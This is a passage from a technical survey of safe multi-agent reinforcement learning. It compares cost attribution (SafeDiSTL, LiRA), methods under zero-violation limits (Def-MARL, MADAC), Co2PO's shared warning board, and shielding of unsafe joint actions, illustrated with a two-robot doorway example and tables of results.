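| MACPO | 9.1 / 0.0 | 7.5 / 0.0 | 31.3 / 4.4 |
| MAPPO, no constraint | 10.4 / 8.8 | 2.6 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.8 |

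With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was about five times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, but the methods differed in other ways too. SafeDiSTL's agents shared one policy network, while those in MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO had separate ones. The two baselines also penalized agents for violations at every step, rather than only for a new maximum.

The equal-charge row tests attribution better because it uses a shared network and the same cost. With one obstacle, equal charging kept the package clear almost as often as SafeDiSTL did, but the team almost never reached the goal, which is the stalemate Zheng and colleagues predicted. A different optimiser for the multiplier raised safe success under equal charging to 5.6%, still far below 35.6%.

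With three obstacles, attribution made the team less safe. SafeDiSTL avoided violations in 17.4% of episodes, compared with 62.2% under equal charging. SafeDiSTL had the highest safe success rate only because the equally charged team never reached the goal. Equal charging would be the better choice here if a crash does serious harm and a failed delivery does not. In navigation, MAPPO-Lagrangian met the constraint slightly more often than SafeDiSTL but reached the goal less often.

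The third task was a traffic network in which six agents control how many vehicles enter a central area. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and the central area was over its limit for 0.3% as long as under MAPPO. Equal charging completed more trips, at 79%, and its time over the limit was similarly low, at 0.5%. A likely reason is that the six agents have similar roles. Any of them can relieve the central area by admitting fewer vehicles, so it matters less which one is charged. Attribution seems most useful when the agents need to respond differently to the same violation.

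### The limits of charging by influence

SafeDiSTL needs the gradients of the dynamics, which are hard to obtain when objects make and break contact. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by repeating the simulation with slightly different actions, which takes more computation. On real robots, this would require a good model or additional risky trials.

The weights also ignore the direction of an agent's influence. A robot in the best position to move the package is charged the most, whether it pushed towards the obstacle or away from it. The weights depend on influence at the step when the violation grows, so a robot that sent the package towards the obstacle earlier may be charged little if it has lost its influence by then. Its local critic predicts only the robot's own charges, so it cannot attribute the later violation to that earlier decision.

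Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost does not make the policy gradient unbiased. Charging all agents equally gives a noisy gradient that is correct on average, while attribution may reduce the noise but bias the gradient.

*Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to assign responsibility after a violation. The rule averages how much each agent changes the outcome by joining a group, over every order in which the agents could join. At the doorway, a collision happens only when a second robot also chooses Go. Each robot comes second in half of the orders, so each bears half of the responsibility. This is a reasonable account of the cause, but it doesn't help the robots decide who should wait next time. An exact calculation also requires evaluating every possible group, and there are 1,024 for ten agents.

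### Charging whoever can adjust most cheaply

*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) allocates the penalty among agents according to its effect on their total reward, rather than who caused the violation. For example, when two robots meet at a narrow corridor and one carries an urgent package, either could yield, but the team loses less if the robot without the package does. The paper's method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier λ for the team and gives agent i a share ρᵢ of the penalty. The shares add up to 1, and in a team of n agents, agent i's penalty weight is n × λ × ρᵢ.

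Unequal shares of the penalty would help even at the doorway, where the robots have a common reward. Suppose both go half the time and λ is 10. With equal shares, Go is worth 5 − 10 × 0.5 = 0 to each robot and Wait is worth 5, so both learn to wait more often. If Robot 2 takes the whole penalty, it loses 20 per collision, and Go is worth 5 − 20 × 0.5 = −5 to it. Robot 1 has no penalty and at first values both actions at 5. As Robot 2 starts to wait, Go becomes the better choice for Robot 1, and the team moves towards a reward of 10 with no collisions.

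Separate multipliers would not produce this difference if every agent received the same team cost. In a test with three buildings that shared a limit on grid electricity, Cao and colleagues started the separate multipliers at equal values. The multipliers stayed equal, and the results were identical to those of a common multiplier.

LiRA learned to place 78% of the penalty on two overcooled buildings, where using less electricity could also improve comfort. Total reward rose from −16,870 to −14,510, and average electricity use above the grid's cap stayed just within its budget. However, results varied enough across the three seeds that at least one must have exceeded the budget. In a driving task, LiRA had 0.89 safety events per 1,000 steps, against a limit of 1. Splitting the penalty equally led to 1.02, and using separate multipliers led to 1.34.

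These are also tests of trained policies, and LiRA's training could add violations of its own. To choose the shares for the buildings, Cao and colleagues ran eight copies of the learners for two updates each, measured the resulting rewards and discarded the copies. They therefore discarded 16 updates for every ten they kept, each with newly collected data. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but on real robots any collisions in the discarded runs would be real violations. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Halving the step size for the shares reduced total reward to −20,670, worse than with equal shares, and average electricity use above the cap exceeded the budget.

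### Using a charge in each approach

An independent learner can train its local cost critic on a charge as it would on any other cost, but obtaining the charge is difficult. Under SafeDiSTL's rule, the agent would have to receive its own charge at every step, along with the team's worst violation so far and the current value of λ. Calculating the charge requires every agent's action and a model of how those actions affect the shared state. The agents could still act independently, but their training would depend on a central calculation.

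Equal charging requires less information, because each agent needs to know only the team's cost. Jordan and colleagues prove convergence for this case but leave costs that differ between agents, such as charges based on influence, to future work.

Sharing experience is riskier, because a charge reflects an agent's position among its teammates. If Agent 3 in the earlier example trains on Agent 1's step, it learns a charge of 1.35 for that action, although Agent 3 itself had no influence on the violation. Agent 3 can learn from the record only if the agents' observations explain why their charges differ. They largely do in SafeDiSTL's transport task, where each robot observes the package, the obstacles and its teammates relative to itself, so a shared network can learn that a robot in one position should steer and a robot in another should push. LiRA's shares depend on an agent's identity instead,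 so a shared policy at the doorway would need agent identifiers to use them.

A centralised critic can estimate how much each agent contributed to a violation without differentiating through the dynamics. A cost critic that receives the joint action can compare the predicted cost of an agent's action with the average across the actions that agent could have taken, as the COMA method does for rewards. The estimate is only as accurate as the critic, which may have been trained on few violations of the relevant kind.

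MACPO is harder to combine with such charges because they depend on teammates' actions, which the theorem by Gu and colleagues does not allow. The shared cost in Zheng and colleagues' experiments also depends on teammates' actions, which may be one reason MACPO did so poorly there.

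## Strict limits and their effect on exploration and return

Dividing a collision penalty well between robots changes which one becomes cautious, but any limit above zero still allows some collisions. If a hazard must never occur, the designer must set the limit to zero. Two robots at the doorway that share a policy then receive no reward. The limit still allows the cooperative solution, in which one goes and the other waits, but a team may not be able to learn it.

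### What an average budget permits

A budget on average cost does not limit the cost of any single episode. With a budget of 25, a team complies if 39 episodes cost nothing and the 40th costs 1,000. Applying the limit to every step does not necessarily prevent this. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single-agent study, uses "stepwise safety" for constraints that cap the expected cost at each time step, so a rare accident can still fit within the limit. Only the strict state-wise constraint, which must hold with certainty, rules out such accidents.

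### A price that can only rise

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, falls only when cost is below the budget. Cost is never negative, so λ cannot fall when the budget is zero. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, explain that this destabilises training because each violation raises λ, and the cost part of the gradient grows in proportion to λ.

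Suppose the doorway robots share a policy, have a budget of zero and use a step size of 10. After 1,000 updates, λ is about 124, each robot goes in 7% of episodes, and the team earns about 1.3. The robots collide in 0.5% of episodes. If each update uses 100 episodes, about six in ten updates contain no collision and push the shared policy towards Go. In the others, each collision carries a penalty of 124, compared with a reward of 10 for getting through. As λ rises, the corrections after collisions become larger relative to the pushes towards Go.

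*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates the extreme case by giving a single agent an impossible constraint, which was never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew without bound, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. Normalising the multiplier prevented the divergence. The multiplier in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) is steadier because it also responds to the current excess, but with a zero budget, the part that accumulates past excesses still never decreases.

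Other optimisers avoid the multiplier. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), a single-agent method, requires each policy update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. An idealised version provably converges to zero cost and to the highest reward any zero-cost policy can earn, at least when the sets of states and actions are finite. The instability therefore comes from the multiplier and is not inevitable under a zero limit.

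### Zero violations during training

These methods are designed to produce a safe final policy. Avoiding violations from the first episode usually requires a safe starting policy, as in MACPO's theorem. The learner also has to know that policy, because its existence alone does not make learning safe, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes.

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) applies the same idea to teams and proves that every policy used during learning can stay within an average budget. The proof requires a known starting policy with a cost strictly below the budget, and the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between that cost and the budget. Two robots that always wait at the doorway have no cost, so their gap equals the budget. Reducing the budget from 0.04 to 0.004 would therefore require 100 times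 as much data. With a budget of zero there is no gap, and the guarantee no longer applies.

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) has the same requirement. It adds to a single agent's return a small weight times the logarithm of the unused budget. As the unused budget approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, which keeps the learner inside the safe region as long as its steps are small enough. With a weight of 0.1 and a budget of 0.04, the doorway robots would settle at a probability of 0.192 instead of 0.2. With a budget of zero, no policy would leave any budget unused, so the robots could not start learning.

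Measuring safety by distance instead of counting accidents can recover some room for exploration. The accident count is zero whether two robots miss each other by a centimetre or by a metre, but the safety margin is much larger in the second case. Def-MARL and MADAC, two methods for teams under strict limits, learn from such margins, but neither guarantees safety during training.

### Def-MARL and the epigraph form

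Def-MARL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the price on cost with an allowance for poor task performance. Let L(π) be the team's task loss, which is its return with the sign reversed. Let h(π) be the worst safety value over all agents and steps, positive if any agent is ever unsafe and negative if all of them stay safe. The original problem is to minimise L(π) subject to h(π) ≤ 0. The epigraph form of this problem is

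minimise z subject to min over π of max{ h(π), L(π) − z } ≤ 0

Here z is the allowance, an upper bound on the task loss. For a fixed z, the inner problem is to find the policy that minimizes the larger of the two terms. The outer problem is to find the smallest z for which that value is at most zero. The table gives an invented example with three possible policies at a doorway.

| Policy | h | L | Maximum at z = 5 | Maximum at z = 8 | Maximum at z = 25 |
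|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rush | 0.3 | 5 | **0.3** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Take turns | −0.2 | 8 | 3 | **0** | −0.2 |
| Both wait | −1 | 20 | 15 | 12 | **−1** |

The bold entries mark the best policy for each allowance. Rushing is best under a small allowance and waiting under a very large one. The smallest allowance with a maximum of zero or less is 8, so the chosen policy is taking turns. Training is more stable than with a multiplier because z is only subtracted from the task loss, so a large z does not enlarge the gradient.

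A central machine solves the inner problem during training:

1. It draws random starting states and random allowances, and the agents act with a policy that takes z as an extra input.
2. After each step it subtracts the task loss just incurred from z, so that z is always the allowance that remains.
3. It trains a centralised critic to predict the team's future task loss, and a local critic to predict each agent's worst future safety value.
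4. It updates the policy with PPO, using the larger of the predicted safety value and the predicted loss minus z.

The agents solve the outer problem themselves during execution. Each one searches for the smallest zᵢ at which its local critic predicts no violation. In theory, connected agents then exchange these values and all adopt the largest, because the agent in most danger needs that allowance. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as a central calculation if the inner problem is solved exactly and no two allowances lead to the same loss.

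Some of the random allowances are too small for any safe policy to meet, and under these the agents learn to do the task well but unsafely. In the table, both robots learn to rush when z = 5. Def-MARL therefore produces unsafe episodes by design, so it should be trained in a simulator.

### Def-MARL in simulation and on drones

Zhang and colleagues compared trained Def-MARL policies with InforMARL under three different collision penalties and with three versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian. They used six navigation tasks and two tasks with jointly controlled walking robots, and measured the share of agents that stayed safe for a whole episode. Def-MARL used the same settings on every task. It was about as safe as the most cautious baselines and had a much lower task loss.

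Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian. One started the multiplier λ at 1 and another at 5, but both used the original code's adjustment rate of 0.0000001, which is so low that they were close to fixed penalties. Only the third version, with a rate of 0.003, properly tests a changing multiplier. It had the worst results on the three-agent navigation tasks, and its training curves were rougher than Def-MARL's.

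In one task, three agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. Agents trained with the baselines left one agent behind to reduce the risk of a collision when the penalty or multiplier was low, and ignored the goals altogether when it was high. Def-MARL's agents covered all three goals under the same limit, so the baselines' agents gave up part of the task because of the baselines' objective.

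The policies did not quite achieve zero violations. On a task in which three agents spread out along a line, 98.6% of agents stayed safe, so between 1.4% and 4.2% of episodes contained a violation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy trained with eight agents on 512 agents, and 99.5% of them stayed safe, leaving an average of about 2.6 unsafe agents per episode.

Errors in the local critics explain some of these failures. The agents can compensate by accepting only allowances at which the critic predicts safety with a margin. On the line task, the largest margin tested raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100%, but also raised the task loss from 0.102 to 0.127. Safety rates were 97–99% whether or not the agents exchanged allowances, and the main experiments left the exchange out. The agents still received information from their neighbours through a graph network.

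The researchers then flew the policies on small Crazyflie drones and compared them with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the drones. Def-MARL completed the corridor task in all 16 runs with three drones and all nine runs with seven. A decentralised planner with assigned goals succeeded in 62.5% of runs. A central planner succeeded in 87.5% of runs with assigned goals and in none without them. In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view. Def-MARL's drones lost sight of it for 85.5 time steps on average, compared with 206 for central planning and 251 for decentralised planning.

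Def-MARL had no safety violations on hardware in the main comparisons, but 16 successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. The hardware tests also didn't compare it with any other learning method. Zhang and colleagues note that the theory ignores disturbances and communication delays.

A limit at every step also leaves the time between steps unchecked. In the simulated navigation tasks, a step lasts 0.03 seconds, long enough for two agents at top speed to close a distance greater than an agent's radius. In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to decisions at irregular intervals and search for the allowance during training. They report more stable training and better performance than the safe baselines.

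### MADAC and the states that can stay safe

MADAC, from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, addresses the problem of robots approaching a doorway too fast to brake. It tries to learn the set of states from which the team can remain safe forever, which control theorists call a controlled invariant set, and lets the agents pursue reward only within that set.

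The method uses a safety margin m(s), which is negative if the team is unsafe in state s. The safety value function V then looks ahead to the worst future margin:

V(s) = γₕ min{ m(s), V(s′) }

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose two robots have margins of 2 metres, 1 metre and −0.5 metres over three steps. With γₕ = 0.9, the discounted margins are 1.8, 0.81 and −0.36, and the safety value at the start is the lowest, −0.36. The robots are 2 metres clear of trouble and already outside the safe set, at least under their current policy. A state belongs to the set if its value is zero or more.

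Each agent has a safety policy, which ignores reward, and a task policy. MADAC alternates between two kinds of policy iteration:

1. The agents update their safety policies one at a time, in random order. Each picks the actions that give the highest safety value, given its teammates' latest policies. The safe set can only grow.
2. The agents update their task policies one at a time. Inside the safe set, each picks the action with the highest expected return among those that keep the team in the set, given its teammates' latest policies. Outside it, each copies its safety policy.

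At the doorway, this leads to the cooperative solution without any collisions. Suppose the safety policies make both robots wait. Robot 1 updates first and is allowed to go and earn 10, since Robot 2 is waiting. Robot 2 updates next and can now only wait. The team reaches the best outcome under a limit of zero because the robots update one at a time and each robot's permitted actions depend on what the other will do.

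Li and Azizan prove that their method converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, a constrained equilibrium like the one that Jordan and colleagues' independent learners approach. This equilibrium may also fall short of the best outcome. If the team earned 12 when Robot 2 went first, Robot 1's earlier update would still leave the team at 10, because the robots would have to switch roles together to reach 12. Updating one robot at a time can also leave safe states out of the safe set. For example, two robots carrying a beam may be able to avoid an obstacle only if both turn, and separate updates can fail to find that joint move. The team then loses return by being more cautious than necessary.

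The proof covers finite problems with exact calculations. For large problems, MADAC uses neural networks and a Lagrange multiplier, which removes the strict guarantee. Its policies also take the full state as input. Li and Azizan considered learning the safe set first and the task afterwards, but expect that with neural networks the safety estimates would be unreliable in the new situations the task brings. When agents learn both together, they pursue reward while their safety estimates are still poor.

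### Why fast learners break limits early

Li and Azizan compared MADAC with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant robots, each with two ways of dividing the joints among agents. The robots had to run forward without tipping over. HalfCheetah and Walker2D also had a speed limit, and Ant had to avoid walls. Breaking any of these limits at any step counted as a violation. They ran each method with five random seeds and plotted return and violations during training.

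MADAC got much higher returns than both constrained baselines on all six tasks. On HalfCheetah, MAPPO-Lagrangian became about as safe as MADAC, but on Walker2D and Ant it violated the limits more often. MACPO did worst overall and failed to learn a policy without violations even on HalfCheetah, the simplest robot.

Differences in base algorithm probably explain part of the difference in return. MADAC builds on HASAC, which reuses old experience, while both baselines discard it after each round. On Ant, MADAC's return was about the same as unconstrained HASAC's and much higher than that of HAPPO, an unconstrained method that discards old experience. A constrained method would be unlikely to beat an unconstrained one by this much unless its base algorithm were better.

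Early in training on HalfCheetah, the safety ranking was reversed, and MACPO had fewer violations than MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Li and Azizan attribute this to MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian being better at finding reward. Both soon learned to run fast and broke the speed limit heavily, then later learned to slow down enough to respect it. MACPO's low early violations therefore reflected slow learning more than careful exploration.

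Which method is safer over the whole of training depends on how long training lasts. Suppose a fast learner commits 200 violations per episode for 100 episodes and none afterwards, while a slow learner commits 10 in every episode. The slow learner has fewer total violations until episode 2,000, and more from then on. Li and Azizan do not total the violations, so their results do not show which method is safer over the whole of training on HalfCheetah. Early violation rates are hard to interpret without the return, since a team that barely moves also commits few violations.

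### Co2PO and warnings on a shared board

Many accidents happen because agents don't know what their teammates are about to do. In *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), agents warn one another. Each agent uses its own observation to predict the probability that it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the probability is above a threshold, the agent posts four items to a shared board: a summary of its position, a learned description of its intent, a signal for whether it will yield, and the predicted probability. Before acting, every agent reads the posts from the teammates whose position summaries are most similar to its own.

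Co2PO trains agents with centralised critics, a Lagrange multiplier, the clipped PPO update and a small penalty for posting. Its budget applies on average, so it is less strict than Def-MARL or MADAC. It also lets agents communicate during execution, contrary to the usual assumption.

Patel and Truong compared methods by feasible return, the best return at any evaluation where the average cost was within the budget of 25. The table gives results for four tasks with speed limits, with MAPPO-Lagrangian first and Co2PO second. The last column gives the share of evaluation episodes with a cost above 25.

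| Task | Feasible return | Final cost | Peak average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x3 HalfCheetah | 1,904 / 2,054 | 1.1 / 15.2 | 3 / 133 | 0% / 30% |
| 6x1 HalfCheetah | 1,778 / 1,894 | 2.2 / 8.9 | 4 / 154 | 0% / 29% |
| 2x4 Ant | 1,315 / 1,418 | 1.4 / 13.8 | 3 / 133 | 0% / 45% |
| 4x2 Ant | 1,374 / 1,468 | 1.5 / 11.3 | 4 / 126 | 0% / 42% |

Co2PO's feasible return was about 7% higher on average, but it far exceeded the budget during training, while MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within it at every evaluation. On 2x4 Ant, Co2PO reportedly took 2.8 million of the 3 million training steps to comply. Patel and Truong say the early violations are intentional and allow faster exploration, but acknowledge that such violations may be unacceptable in some real systems.

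The board seems to account for the higher return. Without it, Co2PO's feasible return fell to 1,907 on 2x3 HalfCheetah and 1,365 on 4x2 Ant, almost exactly MAPPO-Lagrangian's results. More communication did not help. When every agent posted at every step, feasible return was 1,915 on HalfCheetah and 1,284 on Ant. Hazard prediction mattered most on 4x2 Ant, where removing its training signal cut feasible return to 566 and raised the final cost to 28.2, above the budget.

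Since the agents are again parts of one robot, the board may have helped them synchronise their movements, and the tests provide little evidence about whether separate robots would yield to one another. Tasks where agents pursue separate goals in a shared space are closer to that problem, and Co2PO did poorly on them. On the two harder multi-goal tasks, every method exceeded the budget in every evaluation episode. On the easiest one, every method had zero cost.

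### The limit, the optimiser or missing information

In the speed tasks, the limit itself lowers return because reward rises with speed. Unconstrained MAPPO finished with a return of 3,068 on 2x3 HalfCheetah at a cost of 667, and a team that obeyed the limit could not be expected to match that return. But MAPPO-Lagrangian used almost none of its cost budget, as in *Safety-Gymnasium*, so the optimiser probably caused some of its lost return.

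No method incurred any cost on the easiest multi-goal task, so the limit never mattered and differences in return reflect the optimiser. The best returns ranged from 0.7 for MACPO to 13 for HAPPO, with MAPPO-Lagrangian at 7.1 and Co2PO at 10. The limit therefore cannot explain MACPO's low return, though on a task with hazards it could easily be mistaken for the reason.

Caution can also raise return when accidents interfere with the task. At the doorway, robots that share a policy earn 3.2 if each goes with probability 0.8 and 5 if each goes with probability 0.5. More caution lowers the return only when the probability falls below 0.5. Patel and Truong found a similar pattern on one of the harder multi-goal tasks, where HAPPO had both the highest return and the lowest cost, although it has no constraint. Safety violations made the drones' decentralised planning problem unsolvable, so the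 drones also failed to reach their goals.

In Co2PO's speed tasks, training agents to predict hazards up to eight steps ahead, instead of only in the current step, reduced the average final cost from 19.3 to 9.4 and slightly raised the average return, from 1,608 to 1,644. The cost did not fall steadily as agents predicted further ahead, since it was 12.3 at three steps and 16.3 at five.

One message between the two identical robots at the doorway is enough to remove the conflict between a zero limit and the return, but the effect of losing that message depends on what Robot 2 does when it hears nothing. If Robot 1 announces that it will go, and Robot 2 goes unless it hears this, then losing 1% of messages causes collisions in 1% of episodes. If Robot 2 waits unless Robot 1 tells it to go, the team loses a reward when a message is lost, but the robots never collide as a result. Co2PO's posts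 are warnings, like Robot 1's announcement in the first case, so an empty board can mean either that there is no danger or that every agent has failed to predict it.

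## Blocking unsafe actions during training

A warning prevents an accident only if an agent has predicted the danger. Penalties and cost budgets take effect only after the team has had some accidents, which is too late if a single crash can destroy a robot. Another family of methods therefore checks each action before the robots carry it out.

Larger penalties are not a reliable alternative to blocking unsafe actions. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of independent Q-learners to cross small grid maps and varied the penalty for colliding with each other. Higher penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions, and they made the agents take longer routes. On two of the four maps, some agents stopped pursuing their targets.

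Penalties can also lose their effect during training. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* that a penalty discourages unsafe behaviour only while the penalised episodes remain in the replay buffer. Once the agents behave well, safe experience gradually replaces the old collisions, and the agents may have to learn to avoid collisions again.

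### How a shield works

A shield sits between the agents' policies and the environment. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build theirs before training and then run it at every step:

1. The designer writes a model of how joint actions change the part of the state that matters for safety, such as the distance between two robots.
2. The designer writes a safety specification, a rule about what must never happen. The usual language is linear temporal logic, in which "always not collision" is a complete specification.
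3. A program marks every state that breaks the rule as losing. It then marks every state in which no joint action is certain to avoid a losing state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. In each remaining state, the safe action set contains the joint actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.
5. During training, the shield passes safe actions on to the environment and replaces unsafe ones. Some shields instead remove unsafe actions from the list before the agents choose.

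The repetition in step 3 catches dangers several time steps away. Suppose a robot can change its speed by at most one cell per time step and is moving at speed 3 with two free cells before a wall. Even if it slows to 2, it uses up both cells, and its next speed is at least 1, so it hits the wall. The program first marks "speed 2, no free cells" as losing, and then "speed 3, two free cells".

A team with a safety model may still need to learn by trial and error, because a safety model can be much simpler than one for planning. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis used a single shield on four different maps, because it tracked only the robots' relative positions and contained nothing about walls or rewards.

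A shield's proof of safety is reliable only if its model is correct. With a wrong model, the shield can allow a collision despite the proof. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model that had subtle but serious bugs before they arrived at an accurate one.

### Who may go through the doorway

At the doorway, a central shield receives both robots' proposed actions and has to block only one combination, Go-Go. Separate shields that cannot communicate must each allow or block one robot's action without information about the other's.

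| Shield | Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Go or Wait | Go or Wait, but not both Go | 10 |
| Separate, each safe whatever the other robot does | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| Separate, with right of way for Robot 1 | Go or Wait | Wait | 10 |

The second row shows the problem with careless decentralisation. Go is safe for either robot only if the other waits, so a shield that must account for every possible action of the partner never permits Go. In the third row, the designer has decided in advance which robot may go, and the team can reach the best return without communicating.

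A central shield can raise the return as well as prevent collisions. Suppose each robot independently proposes Go half the time. In a quarter of episodes both propose it, and the shield changes one action to Wait. The team then earns 10 in three episodes out of four, so its average return is 7.5, compared with 5 without the shield.

But the robots can come to depend on the shield. If both always propose Go, the shield lets one through every time and the team earns 10. Without the shield, the same policies make the robots collide in every episode. In Gadipudi and colleagues' experiments, robots trained with a standard algorithm and a filter collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed.

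ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce agents' dependence on the shield by penalising each agent whose action it changes. If the shield always changes Robot 2's action, Robot 2 learns to wait, and the team can eventually do without the shield. If the shield instead chooses at random which robot's action to change, both robots receive the same penalty on average and neither learns a role.

### Central and factored shields

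A central shield needs the joint state and every proposed action at every step. The effort of building one grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore also developed factored shields, each of which covers one area, such as a three-by-three block of cells, and checks whichever agents are inside. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is.

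Both kinds guarantee that the team never breaks the specification, during training or afterwards, provided the model is right. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested them with CQ-learning, in which agents learn independently except where they detect a conflict with another agent. They ran independent Q-learning only without a shield, as a baseline. The table gives the average reward, then the number of collisions, in ten test episodes after training. The collision counts appear to be totals for the ten episodes, since agents that collided 72.6 times in one episode would have lost far more reward than they did.

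| Map | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | −10.2 / 20.3 | 89.5 / 0.4 | 93.9 / 0 | 93.7 / 0 |
| Pentagon | −19.2 / 11.6 | 89.0 / 0.2 | 88.4 / 0 | 84.9 / 0 |
| MIT | 77.3 / 0 | 30.4 / 0.9 | 73.9 / 0 | 38.0 / 0 |
| SUNY | −160.2 / 72.6 | 84.8 / 0.3 | 88.4 / 0 | 83.8 / 0 |

The central shield raised the reward on three maps and barely lowered it on the fourth. Factored shields did nearly as well except on the MIT map, where their reward was about half that of the central shield.

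A second experiment counted collisions while four agents trained for 20,000 episodes with MADDPG, a method with centralised critics. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times on a task called "cross" and 14,419 times on one called "antipodal". With factored shields, they never collided. Rewards were similar with and without shields on "cross", but shielding lowered the reward on "antipodal".

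### Right of way for independent learners

Melcer and colleagues were the first to run shields on agents that neither train nor act together. Their method splits a central shield into one shield per agent before training begins. In each state, it picks one safe joint action and then tries to add further actions, one agent at a time, keeping an addition only if every combination of the permitted actions remains safe.

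Suppose the procedure starts from Wait-Wait at the doorway. It adds Go for Robot 1 because Go-Wait is safe, then rejects Go for Robot 2 because that would permit Go-Go. Robot 1 now has right of way only because the procedure checked it first.

Each agent must be able to work out the same description of the situation, such as the robots' relative positions, on its own, but it does not need to know which actions the others have chosen. Melcer and colleagues prove that the separate shields enforce everything the central shield does.

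The agents lost little freedom in these tests. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, of which the central shield permitted 23.3 on average and the separate shields 22.1. Right of way matters only when the agents are close together. The table gives returns for independent learners after training, with the unshielded agents' violations per 100 test episodes in brackets. Agents with either kind of shield had no violations.

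| Task | Central shield | Separate shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, fixed start | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 (12.3) |
| Pentagon, fixed start | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 (4.8) |
| ISR, random start | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 (2.0) |
| SUNY, random start | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 (0.4) |
| Momentum, full observation, random start | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 (2.8) |
| Momentum, positions only, random start | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 (115.7) |

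In the last two tasks, two particles with momentum must swap places diagonally without colliding or drifting too far apart. Agents that see only positions cannot tell how fast they are approaching each other, and without a shield they averaged more than one violation per episode. The shields calculated the speed from successive positions, so they supplied information that the policies lacked. This probably explains much of the higher return.

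These results are strong evidence that independent learners can train without violations and keep most of their return. But each task had only two agents, and the grid shield still had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed the redundant ones.

### Shields that merge and split

Factored shields can be too cautious at the borders between areas. If one robot tries to enter a cell in the next area that a second robot is about to leave, the shield makes the first robot wait because the second robot's departure is not yet certain. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) avoids this by attaching shields to agents instead of areas. When agents come close, their shields merge to check the joint action, then split when the agents move apart.

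Each shield checks only the next k steps, which makes it fast enough to run during training. It needs the states and proposed actions of the agents in its group, and a model of how they move. Xiao and colleagues argue that this keeps every step safe, but it can do so only if the agents can brake within k steps. If a robot needs four steps to stop and the shield checks only three, the shield can allow an acceleration that makes a crash unavoidable.

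On four grid maps with four agents, neither factored nor dynamic shields allowed a collision during training. With dynamic shields, the agents earned higher rewards and reached their targets in fewer steps. However, if all the agents gather in one place, the dynamic shields merge into a single central shield, which again requires exponential computation.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the need for a hand-written model by learning one from 300,000 samples of experience. With the learned model, the reported safety rate, apparently the share of test steps without a collision, stayed above 90% with up to eight agents, but this is well short of zero violations. The agents gathered the samples by acting randomly without a shield, so learning the model on real robots could itself cause many collisions.

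### Shields built on promises

Separate shields can limit a team's reward by giving right of way to the wrong robot. Suppose Robot 2 carries an urgent package, and the team receives a reward of 12 if Robot 2 goes first but only 10 if Robot 1 does. If the shields favour Robot 1, the team can't get more than 10, however well it learns. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by preparing several safe arrangements in advance and letting the team learn which one gives the highest reward.

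Each arrangement is a contract, a set of promises, one per agent. For example, if Robot 2 promises to always wait, Go is safe for Robot 1. A program checks all the promises together to confirm that they imply the safety specification and that the agents can keep them by each following a separate list of permitted actions.

In the paper's Pressure Plate task, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through to the goal, and the runner must always have a way back. Without promises, separate shields must allow for the possibility that a holder steps off its plate at any moment, so they keep the runner away from the doors altogether. If the holders promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

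During training, the team uses one contract for a block of episodes and then picks the contract C with the highest value of

average recent return + β √( log(1 + N) / N_C )

where N_C counts the recent blocks under contract C, N is the total for all contracts, and β sets how strongly the team favours contracts it has rarely tried. At the doorway, one contract would eventually average 10 and the other 12, and the team would mostly use the second. Since it switches only between episodes and every contract has passed the check, the search causes no violations.

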